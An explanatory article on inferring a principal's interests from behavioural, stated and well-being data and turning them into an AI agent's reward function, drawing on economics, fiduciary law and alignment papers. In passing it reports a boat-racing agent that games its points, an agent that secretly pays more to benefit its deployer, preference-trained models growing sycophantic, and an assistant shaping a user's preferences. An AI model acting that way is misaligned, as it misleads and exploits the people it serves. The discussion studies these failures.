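# How to infer a principal's best interests from data and turn them into an AI agent's objective

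## The task, its steps and the basic tools

An AI agent that acts for a person or group, called the principal, needs an objective, which is a measure of which outcomes are better and which are worse. One way to supply it is for a designer to gather records of what the principal does, says and experiences, infer from them what is good for the principal, and write the answer as a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number, with higher meaning better. The agent then picks its actions to get the highest total it can. The designer is trying to capture the principal's best interests, meaning what is in fact good for them in the matters the agent handles, which may differ both from what they ask for and from what they choose.

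Economists worked on inferring people's interests from their choices long before computer scientists did. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson introduced "revealed preference" in 1938 to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. Daniel McFadden developed a statistical model of choice in 1973, and John Rust extended the method in 1987 to choices that unfold over time. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem to machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where the task is to extract a reward function from behaviour the analyst assumes is optimal. They recognised the main difficulty, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons instead of demonstrations. People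 watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, and about an hour of these judgments was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name route recommendation in Google Maps as the largest published application they know of, with 360 million parameters, 110 million trips and a 16–24% improvement in route quality.

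### Why instructions are not enough

Someone who says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" has left out the restaurant, the hour and the size of the party. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents 130 phone tasks with similar details missing. The agents could find some of these details in a log of 3,051 past events from one invented user's life, but had to ask a simulated version of that user for the rest. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, averaged 91.6% on carrying out the operations (a booking exists) and 69.4% on suiting the user (it is the right table at the right time). It got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks, but one wrong detail fails a whole task, so the first two figures give a fairer idea of the gap between carrying out a task and suiting the user. The agents also asked too little, and none obtained more than about 44% of the details that only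 the user could supply.

Agents can complete a task while breaking rules that the principal left unstated. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 48 tasks so that the goal, context or constraints were vague or missing. When the constraints were vague or missing, agents finished the work almost as often as under full instructions (2.1 percentage points less), but their compliance with the intended rules fell by 73 points. The scoring counts rules that nobody had told the agent, so a capable agent could fail, but breaking those rules can still harm the principal, for example when the agent opens private files. In *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), the best of 16 models passed 48.3% of 205 scenarios that depended on unspoken requirements such as privacy and accessibility.

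In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) use contracts between people to argue that writing longer instructions isn't enough. A complete contract would fix what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, and nobody writes such contracts. An order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 looks complete, but neither side means it to hold if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Contracts have gaps because people fail to foresee things, because drafting costs more than it is worth, and because some matters are hard to describe unambiguously or prove later. Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, and also because known learning techniques can't implement some rewards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a mistaken reward function is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment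 Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every pairing of input and output.

A second reason is that the principal may lack the expertise to say what the agent should do, however easy it is to give instructions. Benthall and Shekman (2023) point out in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* that people hire doctors, lawyers and financial advisers because acquiring the expertise themselves would be very inefficient. A patient cannot list what the surgeon ought to do and can hardly check it afterwards. The law addresses this problem with fiduciary duty, an obligation of loyalty and care that extends beyond the terms of the contract. An agent that did only what its principal spelled out would fail to provide much of the help the principal wanted from it.

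Designers also find it hard to specify what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function would measure whether a table is clean. But most people can recognise a clean table, and people can often recognise a good result that they could neither define nor demonstrate. Data about their judgments and choices can therefore provide information that instructions do not.

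Data, like instructions, are incomplete. A log of past dinners may show which restaurant is the usual one, but not how many guests are coming tomorrow. Benthall and Shekman also stress that a reward function a designer learns from observations is at best a proxy for the true one. Inference can supply some of what instructions leave out, but the agent will still have to ask questions.

### The steps, and an example

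Benthall and Shekman offer designers and auditors a rubric that begins with legal and social questions because, in their view, the technical answers depend on the legal and social ones. The steps below follow the same order but cover the technical steps in the middle in more detail.

1. Principal and target: the designer decides whose interests count and what an interest is, which settles what the data ought to measure.
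2. Evidence: the designer collects choices, statements and outcomes, and corrects for how they came about, which yields a dataset with known weaknesses.
3. Inference: the designer looks for the reward function that best accounts for the dataset, under stated assumptions about how people choose, and ends with an estimate for each principal.
4. Aggregation: if there are several principals, the designer combines their estimates into one ranking of outcomes.
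5. Encoding: the designer turns that ranking into an objective, with whatever limits it needs, and the agent trains or plans against it.
6. Testing: the designer checks whether people actually fare better with the agent, and a bad result sends the work back to whichever step went wrong.

One example will run through all six. An assistant chooses what a person watches and reads in the evening. It has a log of everything she has played, some ratings, and perhaps sleep data from a watch. She enjoys her series, but she gets up at half past six, so each extra episode shortens her sleep. She has never written down how she would trade viewing against rest, and her answer at ten at night would probably differ from her answer the next morning. On most nights in the log, she lets the next episode run. The hard part is judging whether that is evidence of what is good for her.

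### A wrong objective, or a right one badly pursued

An agent can serve this viewer badly for two separate reasons. The first is that its objective is wrong. If the objective is minutes watched, an agent that keeps her up until one in the morning has done what it was built to do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the same failure in a boat-racing video game, where OpenAI rewarded a learning system with points. The system learned to score well by circling a cluster of targets, and it never finished the race.

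Now suppose the objective weighs sleep and pleasure correctly, but the agent pursues it badly because the learning algorithm has settled on a poor routine, offering her the same dull documentary every night. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that such algorithms can converge on inferior behaviour with no diagnostic sign.

Scoring the agent's behaviour by its own objective helps to separate the two cases. If the agent scores high but the principal is worse off, this suggests a fault in the objective, while a low score suggests a fault in the optimisation. The distinction matters because a better algorithm would solve the viewer's problem with the documentary, but in the boat race it would only make the boat circle more efficiently. Inferring interests from data is a way to correct wrong objectives. Fixing poor optimisation is part of the design of learning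 algorithms, which is a separate subject.

### States, actions and value

Most of the methods describe the agent's situation in the same terms. A state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as the hour, how tired the viewer is and what is in the queue. An action is something the agent can do, such as starting another episode or suggesting that she stop. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. The reward function r(s,a) gives the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of rewards that come later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 today if it comes tomorrow and as 8.1 if it comes the day after.

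The value of a state, V(s), is the largest total of discounted reward that the agent can expect to collect from there on. It satisfies an equation due to Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + discount × expected V(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and "expected" means an average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The whole bracket is the action value, usually written Q(s,a). It is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. In each state, the best policy takes the action with the largest Q. V appears on both sides of the equation, which has exactly one solution. One way to find it is to guess V, compute the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. Rawat and Rust explain that the discount factor determines how fast the error shrinks, so convergence is slow when the factor is close to 1.

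A toy version of the viewer's week, with invented rewards, illustrates the equation. Each evening she starts out rested or tired, and the assistant runs late or stops early.

| Evening begins | Assistant's action | Reward | Next evening begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | Run late | 3 | Tired |
| Rested | Stop early | 2 | Rested |
| Tired | Run late | 1 | Tired |
| Tired | Stop early | 0 | Rested |

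On any single night, running late earns 1 more than stopping early. But when later nights count too, with a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to stop early every night. From a rested start, that policy is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + ... = 20. Running late every night is worth 12, and running late once and then stopping early every night is worth 19.2.

If the discount factor falls below 0.5, the best policy changes to running late every night, even though the rewards in the table stay the same. Benthall and Shekman have auditors ask whether the system discounts future rewards, and by how much. The answer matters because two designers could agree on how good each evening is and still build assistants with opposite policies if they chose different discount factors.

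### From choices back to rewards

The calculation so far derives behaviour from rewards. Inferring rewards from behaviour requires an assumption about how a person's choices depend on their rewards, and that assumption has to allow for choices that vary. As Rawat and Rust note, different people in the same recorded state typically choose differently, and a model in which everyone with the same rewards makes the same perfect choice cannot explain that. Nor can it explain why one viewer's choices vary from night to night.

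The usual assumption is the Boltzmann choice rule, which economists call the multinomial logit and machine-learning researchers the softmax. The probability that a person chooses option a is proportional to exp(b × r(a)):

P(a) = exp(b × r(a)) / [ sum of exp(b × r(a′)) over all the options a′ ]

The consistency parameter b measures how reliably the person's choices follow their rewards. At b = 0, every option is equally likely, whatever its reward. As b grows, the probability of the best option approaches 1. Suppose a film has reward 2 for a viewer, an article 1 and going to bed 0. At b = 1, she picks the film 67% of the time, the article 24% and bed 9%. At b = 3, the film's share rises to 95%. When a choice has later consequences, the action value Q replaces r.

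*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) derives the exponential form of the Boltzmann rule in two ways. In the economists' version, each option's reward gets a random addition that the person knows and the observer does not, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. If the additions are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right), the chance of choosing an option is exactly its Boltzmann probability. In the machine-learning version, the person instead gets a bonus for keeping their choices varied. Kang proves that records of states and actions cannot distinguish the two accounts.

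Which account is right makes no difference to predicting behaviour, because the formula is the same either way, but it can matter a great deal for judging someone's interests. On the economists' account, the viewer made a good decision by switching off early that night, for a reason the log did not capture, perhaps a headache. Someone else might call it a mistake.

With only two options, x and y, the rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model. Write out the probability of choosing x, then divide top and bottom by exp(b × r(x)):

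P(x over y) = exp(b × r(x)) / [ exp(b × r(x)) + exp(b × r(y)) ] = 1 / [ 1 + exp(−b × (r(x) − r(y))) ]

For a given b, the chance of choosing the better option depends only on the gap between the two rewards. At b = 1, a gap of 1 gives a chance of 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

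The formula also works in reverse, which makes it useful for inference. If the viewer chooses the drama over the documentary on 73 evenings out of 100 and b is 1, the estimated gap is 1. If b were 0.5, the same choices would imply a gap of 2. Choices between the two determine only the product of b and the gap, so analysts commonly set b to 1 and measure all rewards on that scale.

The model implies that raters almost never make mistakes when one option is far better than the other, but real people still occasionally press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the 73% becomes 71%, and the predicted probability of choosing the better option never exceeds 95%, however large the gap.

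## Choosing whose interests count and what counts as an interest

Before collecting any data, the designer of the viewer's evening assistant has to decide whom it should work for. Whether another episode starts affects the viewer, the streaming company that runs the assistant, the company's shareholders, who want revenue, and possibly someone trying to sleep in the next room. Data can show what each of them stands to gain or lose, but not which of them the agent should work for.

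### Who the principal is

Benthall and Shekman place this question second in their six-step rubric.

| Step | Main questions |
|---|---|
| Context | In what sector will the system operate, and what are that sector's purposes, roles and rules? |
| Identification | Who are the principals, and do some take priority over others? |
| Assessment | How does the designer measure their interests, with what data and what discounting? Is there already a legal standard? |
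| Aggregation | If there are several principals, whose interests prevail in a conflict? |
| Loyalty | Does the system serve those interests, and does it follow the sector's own rules, such as confidentiality? |
| Care | How much prudence does the context demand, and do the model's built-in assumptions meet that standard? |

Context comes first because a fiduciary's duties apply only to certain matters. A lawyer, for example, owes a client loyalty in legal matters but not in deciding whom to marry. This makes the designer's job easier. Few people can judge what is best for someone else, or even for themselves, but the designer only has to judge what is good for the principal in one role. For the viewer, that covers what she watches and reads and the direct effects on her, including lost sleep, but not whether she should change jobs.

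The law largely determines whose interests come first. Benthall and Shekman note that many AI companies operate under Delaware corporate law, and that their directors' only pressing fiduciary duties are to shareholders. If such a company also acts as a data intermediary in the European Union, helping people exercise their data rights, it owes duties to those people too. It should put them first, because the penalties for failing them would also hurt shareholders. The people who operate a system need not be its principals. For example, a medical AI might serve its patients' best interests while simply obeying the staff who run it.

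The company that deploys an agent is the party whose interests are most likely to conflict with the user's. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and pays $450 because its deployer has a deal with the second seller. The purchase satisfies the instruction, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

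Third parties can limit what the agent does without becoming its principals. Riedl and Desai point out that a principal's authority never overrides the law. The viewer's neighbor, for example, might get a limit on the volume at night but no say in the choice of film.

### Obedience or best interests

Benthall and Shekman describe two ways lawyers read the duty of loyalty. Under the obedience model, the fiduciary follows the beneficiary's directions, while the best-interests model gives the fiduciary more discretion in serving the beneficiary. Benthall and Shekman choose the best-interests model for AI, because instructions to a complex system are always incomplete and the system's design can manipulate what people ask for. Their example is an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by accident. For the same reasons, they don't accept a user's consent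 as proof that the provider has done its duty.

Even an obedient agent needs some discretion. Agency law gives human agents "implied authority" to do what they reasonably understand the task to require. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a principal allows up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. One courier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. If the post has been unreliable lately, the agent may reasonably pay the $95. An agent who spends $150 has probably exceeded their authority and would owe the extra $50.

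So the two models often agree until the principal gives an instruction. If the viewer says "next episode" at 11:40 p.m., an obedient assistant plays it. An assistant serving her best interests might play it, mention the time first, or refuse, and the designer still has to decide how much discretion it has.

### Six possible targets

Once the designer has chosen the viewer as principal, they must decide what to aim for on her behalf. Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six possible aims in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. The table applies them to her evening.

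| Target | Evidence that bears on it | How it can go wrong for the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions: what she tells the agent to do | Her words | She said "keep playing" at eight, and it is still playing at one, with her asleep on the sofa |
| Expressed intentions: what she means | Her words, their context and her answers to questions | It correctly understands that she means to finish the season tonight, and helps her do so before a 6:30 alarm |
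| Revealed preferences: what her behaviour shows she prefers | The viewing log | She usually lets the next episode run, so it always starts one |
| Informed preferences: what she would want if rational and informed | Her choices after seeing finishing times and sleep data | She knows exactly what the episode will cost her and still wants it, so it plays on |
| Interests or well-being: what is best for her, objectively | Her sleep, health and mood, and research on what makes lives go well | A free film is in her interest, so it streams a pirated copy |
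| Values: what the agent morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | Her principles and her community's moral beliefs | Her community disapproves of television on weeknights, so it offers her a sermon |

Data on revealed preferences are accessible, and welfare economists have studied the approach thoroughly. But as Gabriel notes, behaviour provides reliable information only about choices that people actually face, so it is a poor guide to what they want in emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or a strong preference for immediate rewards. They have preferences about how other people should live, some of them malicious. Gabriel also cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone with few opportunities may become reconciled to deprivation, and so want less than they would in better circumstances.

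Using informed preferences corrects for ignorance and bad reasoning, but the designer can no longer infer the objective from the data alone and has to decide which of the viewer's choices to correct. Gabriel, following David Hume, also argues that a person can be fully informed, reason perfectly about means, and still want something self-destructive. Some philosophers reply that it is irrational to pursue worthless ends, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which ends are irrational.

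People disagree less about the main ingredients of well-being, which on most accounts include health, security, education, autonomy and relationships, and this is a strong argument for making interests the target. Gabriel objects that an act can be in someone's interest without being permissible, as theft can be for a thief. He therefore favours values, in the form of principles that let people direct the agent within objective limits. This leaves open which principles to use and who chooses them. For an agent with one principal, a workable reading is that the agent should promote her interests only by means the principles allow.

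A designer can't decide whose interests count, or what counts as an interest, from data alone. Gabriel argues that studying what people do or believe isn't enough to work out what ought to be done, because their actions and beliefs could be mistaken.

### What makes something good for a person

Philosophers disagree about what a person's interests are. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorts their theories into three kinds. According to hedonistic theories, the best thing for someone is whatever would make their life happiest. According to desire-fulfilment theories, it is whatever would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. According to objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

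These theories require different data. A hedonist designer would ask the viewer how she feels during the episode and the next day. A designer who believes in desire fulfilment would study her choices and stated wishes. Because Parfit's definition covers her whole life, her wish at ten at night would not automatically outweigh her wish the next morning. Under an objective list theory that includes health, lost sleep counts against the episode even if she doesn't mind losing it.

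All three theories have problems. Parfit rejects narrow hedonism, which assumes that pleasure and pain are two distinctive kinds of experience. If that is false, a designer can't expect a good comedy and a harrowing drama to produce a common feeling whose amount can be measured. An objective list has to be drawn up by someone, who can then be accused of imposing it on others.

Desire theories have trouble accounting for self-sacrifice. Suppose the viewer willingly stays up for a film she finds dull because a lonely friend wants company, and she knows what she is giving up. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (2011) argues that a voluntary act is the one the person most wants to do. If the act is also informed, standard desire theories imply that it is best for her, so it can't be a self-sacrifice. A designer could count only her desires about her own life, but couldn't identify them from a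 viewing log.

The other common fix is to replace a person's actual desires with those she would have if fully informed. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. To compare all the lives open to her, the fully informed person would have to know what each is like from the inside. But living one life changes how a person responds to another. Someone who has known great luxury can't experience a modest life the way someone who has known nothing else does. One person may therefore be unable to appreciate all these lives from a single point of view. If she forgot each life before trying the next, she wouldn't have all the information at once.

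Sobel's objection is much less damaging to small corrections. If the viewer thinks an episode lasts 40 minutes and it lasts 70, a designer can find out what she would choose if she knew the actual length by telling her. The objection is serious when a designer claims to know what she would want if she knew everything.

### Using a legal standard instead

Lawmakers and courts have sometimes already decided what counts as a principal's interest, which spares the designer much of the inference. Benthall and Shekman describe "reasonable person standards", which codify in law the interests of a normal person in a given role. Their main example is the prudent investor rule for people who manage trusts. An older version, established in the 1830 case *Harvard College v. Amory*, required trustees to put regular income ahead of speculative gains. The modern rule, which many US states have adopted,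 ties the trustee's duty to modern portfolio theory, which weighs the expected return of a whole portfolio against its risk. The trustee's job is then to maximise risk-adjusted returns, without regard to non-monetary aspects of well-being.

A common measure of risk-adjusted return divides the expected return above a safe rate by the standard deviation, which measures how much returns vary. Suppose the safe rate is 2%. A portfolio with oil companies has an expected return of 7% and a standard deviation of 10%, so it scores (7 − 2) / 10 = 0.50. A portfolio without them has an expected return of 6.5% and the same standard deviation, so it scores 0.45. A trustee who applies this measure picks the oil portfolio for every beneficiary, and an auditor can check the calculation.

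However, the rule overrides individual differences. A beneficiary who objects to oil might be willing to give up half a percentage point of annual return, but Benthall and Shekman note that the trustee would not necessarily have a duty to divest for political reasons. They see the same danger in a standard for digital services, since people differ widely in, for instance, how much they care about privacy.

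They nevertheless suggest that courts might develop a "prudent user rule", informed by research on addiction and well-being. For the evening assistant, such a rule might protect eight hours in bed before a working day, which would suit many people but not someone who does well on six. Benthall and Shekman allow designers to combine legal standards with data, so the assistant could start from eight hours and depart from it when there is good evidence that this viewer needs more or less.

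### The case against preferences

The objections so far mostly treat preferences as flawed evidence of what is good for someone, but Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons in a particular setting, so the values are what matter. A person may also be unable to compare two options, whereas a reward function that gives each option a single number always ranks them or gives them equal scores.

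Preferences that change over time are a further problem. After a year with the assistant, the viewer may want different things because she has learned something, her tastes have drifted, or the assistant has trained her to like what it can easily supply. If the assistant serves only her current preferences, it has a reason to shift them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) states that testing whether an agent satisfies expressed preferences therefore can't distinguish an agent that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want.

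Tan and colleagues would instead align an agent with the standards appropriate to its role. For a general-purpose agent, that standard is the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't assume it knows what someone wants or that a preference in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, a good assistant helps the person decide without pretending to know the best answer. It respects the person's values, allows them to change without manipulating them, and takes other people into account. Tan and colleagues add that much existing training already works this way, whatever its developers call it. Raters who compare two answers usually judge which is more helpful or truthful, not which they personally prefer.

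Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, has a broader target: any fixed statement of values that an agent optimises. The argument combines three problems:

- Facts about behaviour don't settle what ought to be done. A person who picks option A may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and the record is the same in every case.
- Some values have no common measure. Keeping them as separate objectives only postpones the problem, because the agent must eventually act on some weighting of them.
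- Agents change the world in which people defined the values. "Consent" may mean explicit approval when a designer writes it down, and mean something else once users approve things out of a trust that the agent has cultivated.

Spizzirri argues that the known remedies undermine one another. Separate objectives need weights, for example, and behavioural data can't supply them.

One reply is that a designer can assume a moral framework and use data only to fill in its details. Spizzirri answers that assuming people have a utility function is itself a moral commitment. That is right, but it is a reason to state and defend the assumption, not to give up on the data. Another reply is to keep updating the objective. Spizzirri agrees with this direction but objects that the agent still optimises a fixed target between updates. How much that matters depends on how quickly things change and how much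 damage the agent can do in the meantime.

Both critiques also make a large exception for limited uses. Tan and colleagues accept a single learned reward in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually say how they trade quality against cost. Spizzirri says that fixed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools with outside monitoring. That description fits an assistant that picks tonight's film fairly well, but not one that shapes her evenings for ten years.

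The alternatives also have gaps. Tan and colleagues offer no definitive list of what makes a good assistant and leave it to society to decide. *Position* (2026) proposes a minimum set of properties that no system may violate and allows many different values beyond it, but that minimum doesn't determine which permissible film the assistant should choose. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a good assistant still has to learn each user's preferences. Under these alternatives, the assistant would treat the preferences it infers as evidence about how to help the user, rather than as the definition of helping.

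### The charge of paternalism

A designer who aims at someone's good instead of what they ask for may impose a view of how they should live. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, considers a developer that changes an assistant to push back on users more often, believing this is better for them. The developer isn't motivated by profit, since it expects engagement to fall, and it announces the change and its reasons in advance. But the change overrides settings that some users had chosen. Lange argues that the developer has exceeded its authority even if it is right about what is good for them. A trustee who invests competently but out of her own ideological commitments does the same kind of wrong.

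Lange's objection has limits. Developers can design the original system largely as they choose, because people sign up for it as it is. They may also change it to comply with the law, prevent abuse or protect children, if that is their real reason. A change based on the developer's own view of users' welfare needs a stronger justification, and the developer should consider offering it as a setting.

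*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) considers someone who asks for advice on the best vape. Erickson would have the agent give information and warn of the risks, as a responsible adviser would, and refuse only egregious requests. Whether to refuse depends on how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects other people. Erickson admits that these factors don't settle every case.

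Leaving people to their choices isn't neutral either, because design decisions, such as making the next episode play automatically, influence those choices. Lange's duty of care requires developers to look for slow harms that users can't see in themselves. Benthall and Shekman cite an argument that a fiduciary may have to correct the principal's inconsistent choices over time and be more patient than the principal. The main question is whether the viewer hasn't noticed a harm or has noticed it and doesn't mind. Lange accepts that this, too, is the developer's judgement, and suggests that independent reviewers could check it.

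The designer can avoid much of the paternalism by asking the user. If she tells the assistant one morning to stop at eleven at night, and can cancel that whenever she likes, it acts on her authority when it stops. Some paternalism remains, because the designer chose to ask in the morning and might have got a different answer at ten that night.

### What the 2026 proposals ask for

The fiduciary proposals of 2026 place the duty on companies. Genasci Smith, Wu and King explain in *Designing Loyalty* (2026) that software has no legal personhood and no assets to pay damages. Erickson similarly answers the objection that a mere tool can't owe anyone loyalty by saying that the companies that design and deploy it can.

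Lange proposes that the people responsible for engagement figures at those companies should not also control the design choices that affect users, that outsiders should review training against users' interests, and that each company should record its reasons. Under these proposals, a company should eliminate a conflict of interest if it can, and otherwise keep it from influencing decisions. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. This is demanding for a company whose agent learns from engagement, because the agent is then optimising partly for the company's commercial interest. Erickson would let companies keep engagement as a goal if they rank it below the user's best interests.

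Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty that applies only when an agent acts on authority delegated by a user, and only within the delegated task. They would start with regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, and could not steer users towards their own products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. Agents would need the user's explicit consent for certain high-stakes actions. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would require agent providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission and would prohibit agents from benefiting at the user's expense.

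Another of their obligations would limit the data designers can use to infer interests. Companies could use data from an agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, and would need informed consent for any other use, including training models. The evening assistant could use the viewer's log to choose her next film, but the company would have to ask her before using the log to train a reward model for everyone.

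## Collecting evidence of what people want and what is good for them

The designer of the evening assistant can watch what the viewer does, ask her what she wants, or measure how well she is doing. Benthall and Shekman name the same three sources of evidence and expect that combining them will work best.

| | Observed behaviour | Stated preferences and ratings | Measured well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
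| What it measures | What the person picks from the options on offer | What the person says matters, or which result they like better | How the person feels, or how they judge their life |
| Example | The log of episodes played | "Nothing after eleven", or four stars for a drama | A morning question about how rested she feels |
| Cost | Almost nothing per record, since the service logs it anyway | Seconds per rating, or a quarter of an hour for a guided conversation | Seconds per question but many questions, or up to 75 minutes for a diary of one day |
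| Known biases | Habit, temptation, and the service's own choice of what to show | Wording, the wish to look good, poor insight into one's own reasons, a taste for long and flattering answers | Mood, memory, and everything else going on in the person's life |
| When to use it | For routine choices that the person has no reason to regret | For limits, reasons and situations that the log doesn't cover | For checking whether serving the person's choices and ratings does them good |

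Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect, and it usually comes from choices with real consequences. But Benthall and Shekman point out that people may want a fiduciary precisely because they can't act in their own best interest. If the viewer installed the assistant to stop herself watching until one in the morning, her log largely records the habit she wants to break. It also depends on what the service showed her. A designer can get better behavioural evidence by having her teach the assistant deliberately, for example by planning a week of evenings that she would be happy with.

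Statements can cover situations that never came up in the log, but the answers depend on how the designer asks. Benthall and Shekman note that people's preferences can be circular. For example, a viewer might prefer the drama to the comedy, the comedy to the documentary, and the documentary to the drama. People also answer differently depending on whether the designer presents the same choice as a gain or a loss. The viewer might agree to "stop now and get eight hours' sleep" but refuse "stop now and miss the ending". People answer surveys carefully only if they have a reason to want accurate results.

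### Measuring well-being

The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, divides subjective well-being into how people evaluate their lives, how they feel, and "eudaimonia", which is roughly whether they find their lives meaningful. Researchers have developed different tools for measuring the first two.

Life-satisfaction scales ask people to judge their lives as a whole. In the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which *Modeling Bivariate Change in Individual Differences* used, people rate five statements from 1 to 7, including "I am satisfied with my life". The scale is quick, but people's answers change over time. Over four rounds of that study, the stability of the individual items was between 0.55 and 0.58, where 1 means perfectly stable. Some of that change will have reflected real changes in people's lives. Answers may also change because, as *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*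 suggests, people probably have no judgement ready and form one when asked, drawing on their mood and whatever they happen to remember. Researchers dispute how much mood matters. Studies have often found that the weather affects people's answers, but a large one found no effect of the weather itself.

Experience sampling records people's feelings as they happen. A phone prompts people during the day with a question such as "How happy do you feel right now?" According to *The Measure Matters*, this method suffers least from errors of memory, because people don't have to recall how they felt. However, the prompts interrupt people, and a designer needs many answers from each person.

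The day reconstruction method replaces the interruptions with a diary. People divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the journey to work, then describe each one and rate how they felt during it. *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience* reports that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues first tried it on 909 working women in Texas, and that the paper version takes 45 to 75 minutes. A diary would record how the viewer felt during the evening's television, which a life-satisfaction score does not.

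Both methods keep the delay between feeling and reporting short. This matters because intense or recent experiences have too much influence on retrospective ratings, as *Can Early Intervention Improve Maternal Well-Being?* explains. If the last episode ended on a thrilling scene, the viewer may remember the whole evening as better than it was.

Even a perfect measure of well-being would be a noisy guide for an agent with a narrow role, because many other things affect how people feel. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran two large randomised experiments before the 2020 US election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.041. An improvement of 0.060 would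 move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

Detecting effects this small takes a large trial. With the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.06² people in each group, or roughly 4,400, to have an 80% chance of finding an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. An assistant that only changes which film comes on, or ends the evening half an hour sooner, probably has a smaller effect than giving up Facebook. The designer can't detect it in one viewer's life-satisfaction scores, because a bad week at work would change them much more.

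A narrow question such as "How rested do you feel?", asked at eight in the morning, is more useful than "How satisfied are you with your life?" because it is much closer to what the assistant can influence. But by choosing that question, the designer has decided in advance that rest is what matters.

### Ratings, bids and behaviour from the same people

If different measures usually agreed, the designer could just use the cheapest. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, took several measures from the same people at the same time. They built on PRISM, a dataset from 2023 in which 1,500 people born in 75 countries described what they wanted from AI and then rated the answers of 21 language models. Two years later, 530 of them came back and held conversations with four models, without knowing which was which:

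- an ordinary version of Meta's Llama model
- a "prompted" Llama model that received a written profile of the participant
- a "pooled" model, which the researchers had trained further on everyone's PRISM ratings
- a "personalised" model, which they had trained on the same ratings but with an extra component for each person.

Participants chose the best of four opening answers. After talking to all four models, they ranked them, rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and made a hypothetical bid for a weekly subscription. The researchers also logged which model each person wrote to first and how much they wrote to each.

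| Model | Share of first choices | Rating, compared with ordinary | Weekly bid, compared with ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Ordinary | 22.0% | | |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

Ratings and bids, both explicit measures, identified the same best model in 72.3% of cases. Explicit measures and behavioural signals agreed in only about 30 to 39% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among four models. A designer with only the behavioural data would often have concluded that a participant preferred a different model from the one they named.

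That is a warning about these particular signals more than about behaviour in general. Participants had to talk to every model long enough to form an opinion, and someone may write more to a model because it keeps misunderstanding them. None of them gave up sleep to continue a conversation, whereas the viewer's log records how she spent her own time, so it may be better evidence of what she wanted at that moment.

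Ratings also have a bias towards flattery. Kirk and colleagues used another language model to score the conversations, and found that training on people's preferences had made the models more sycophantic, meaning quicker to flatter and agree (by 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 10). The trained models also acted more like a friend (by 0.63) and gave longer answers. Participants gave higher ratings for all three. With length held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with 2.25 more rating points, though useful qualities counted for more, with an extra point for being specific going with 4.88 more. The whole session took about 52 minutes, which is too short to show what months of flattery would do.

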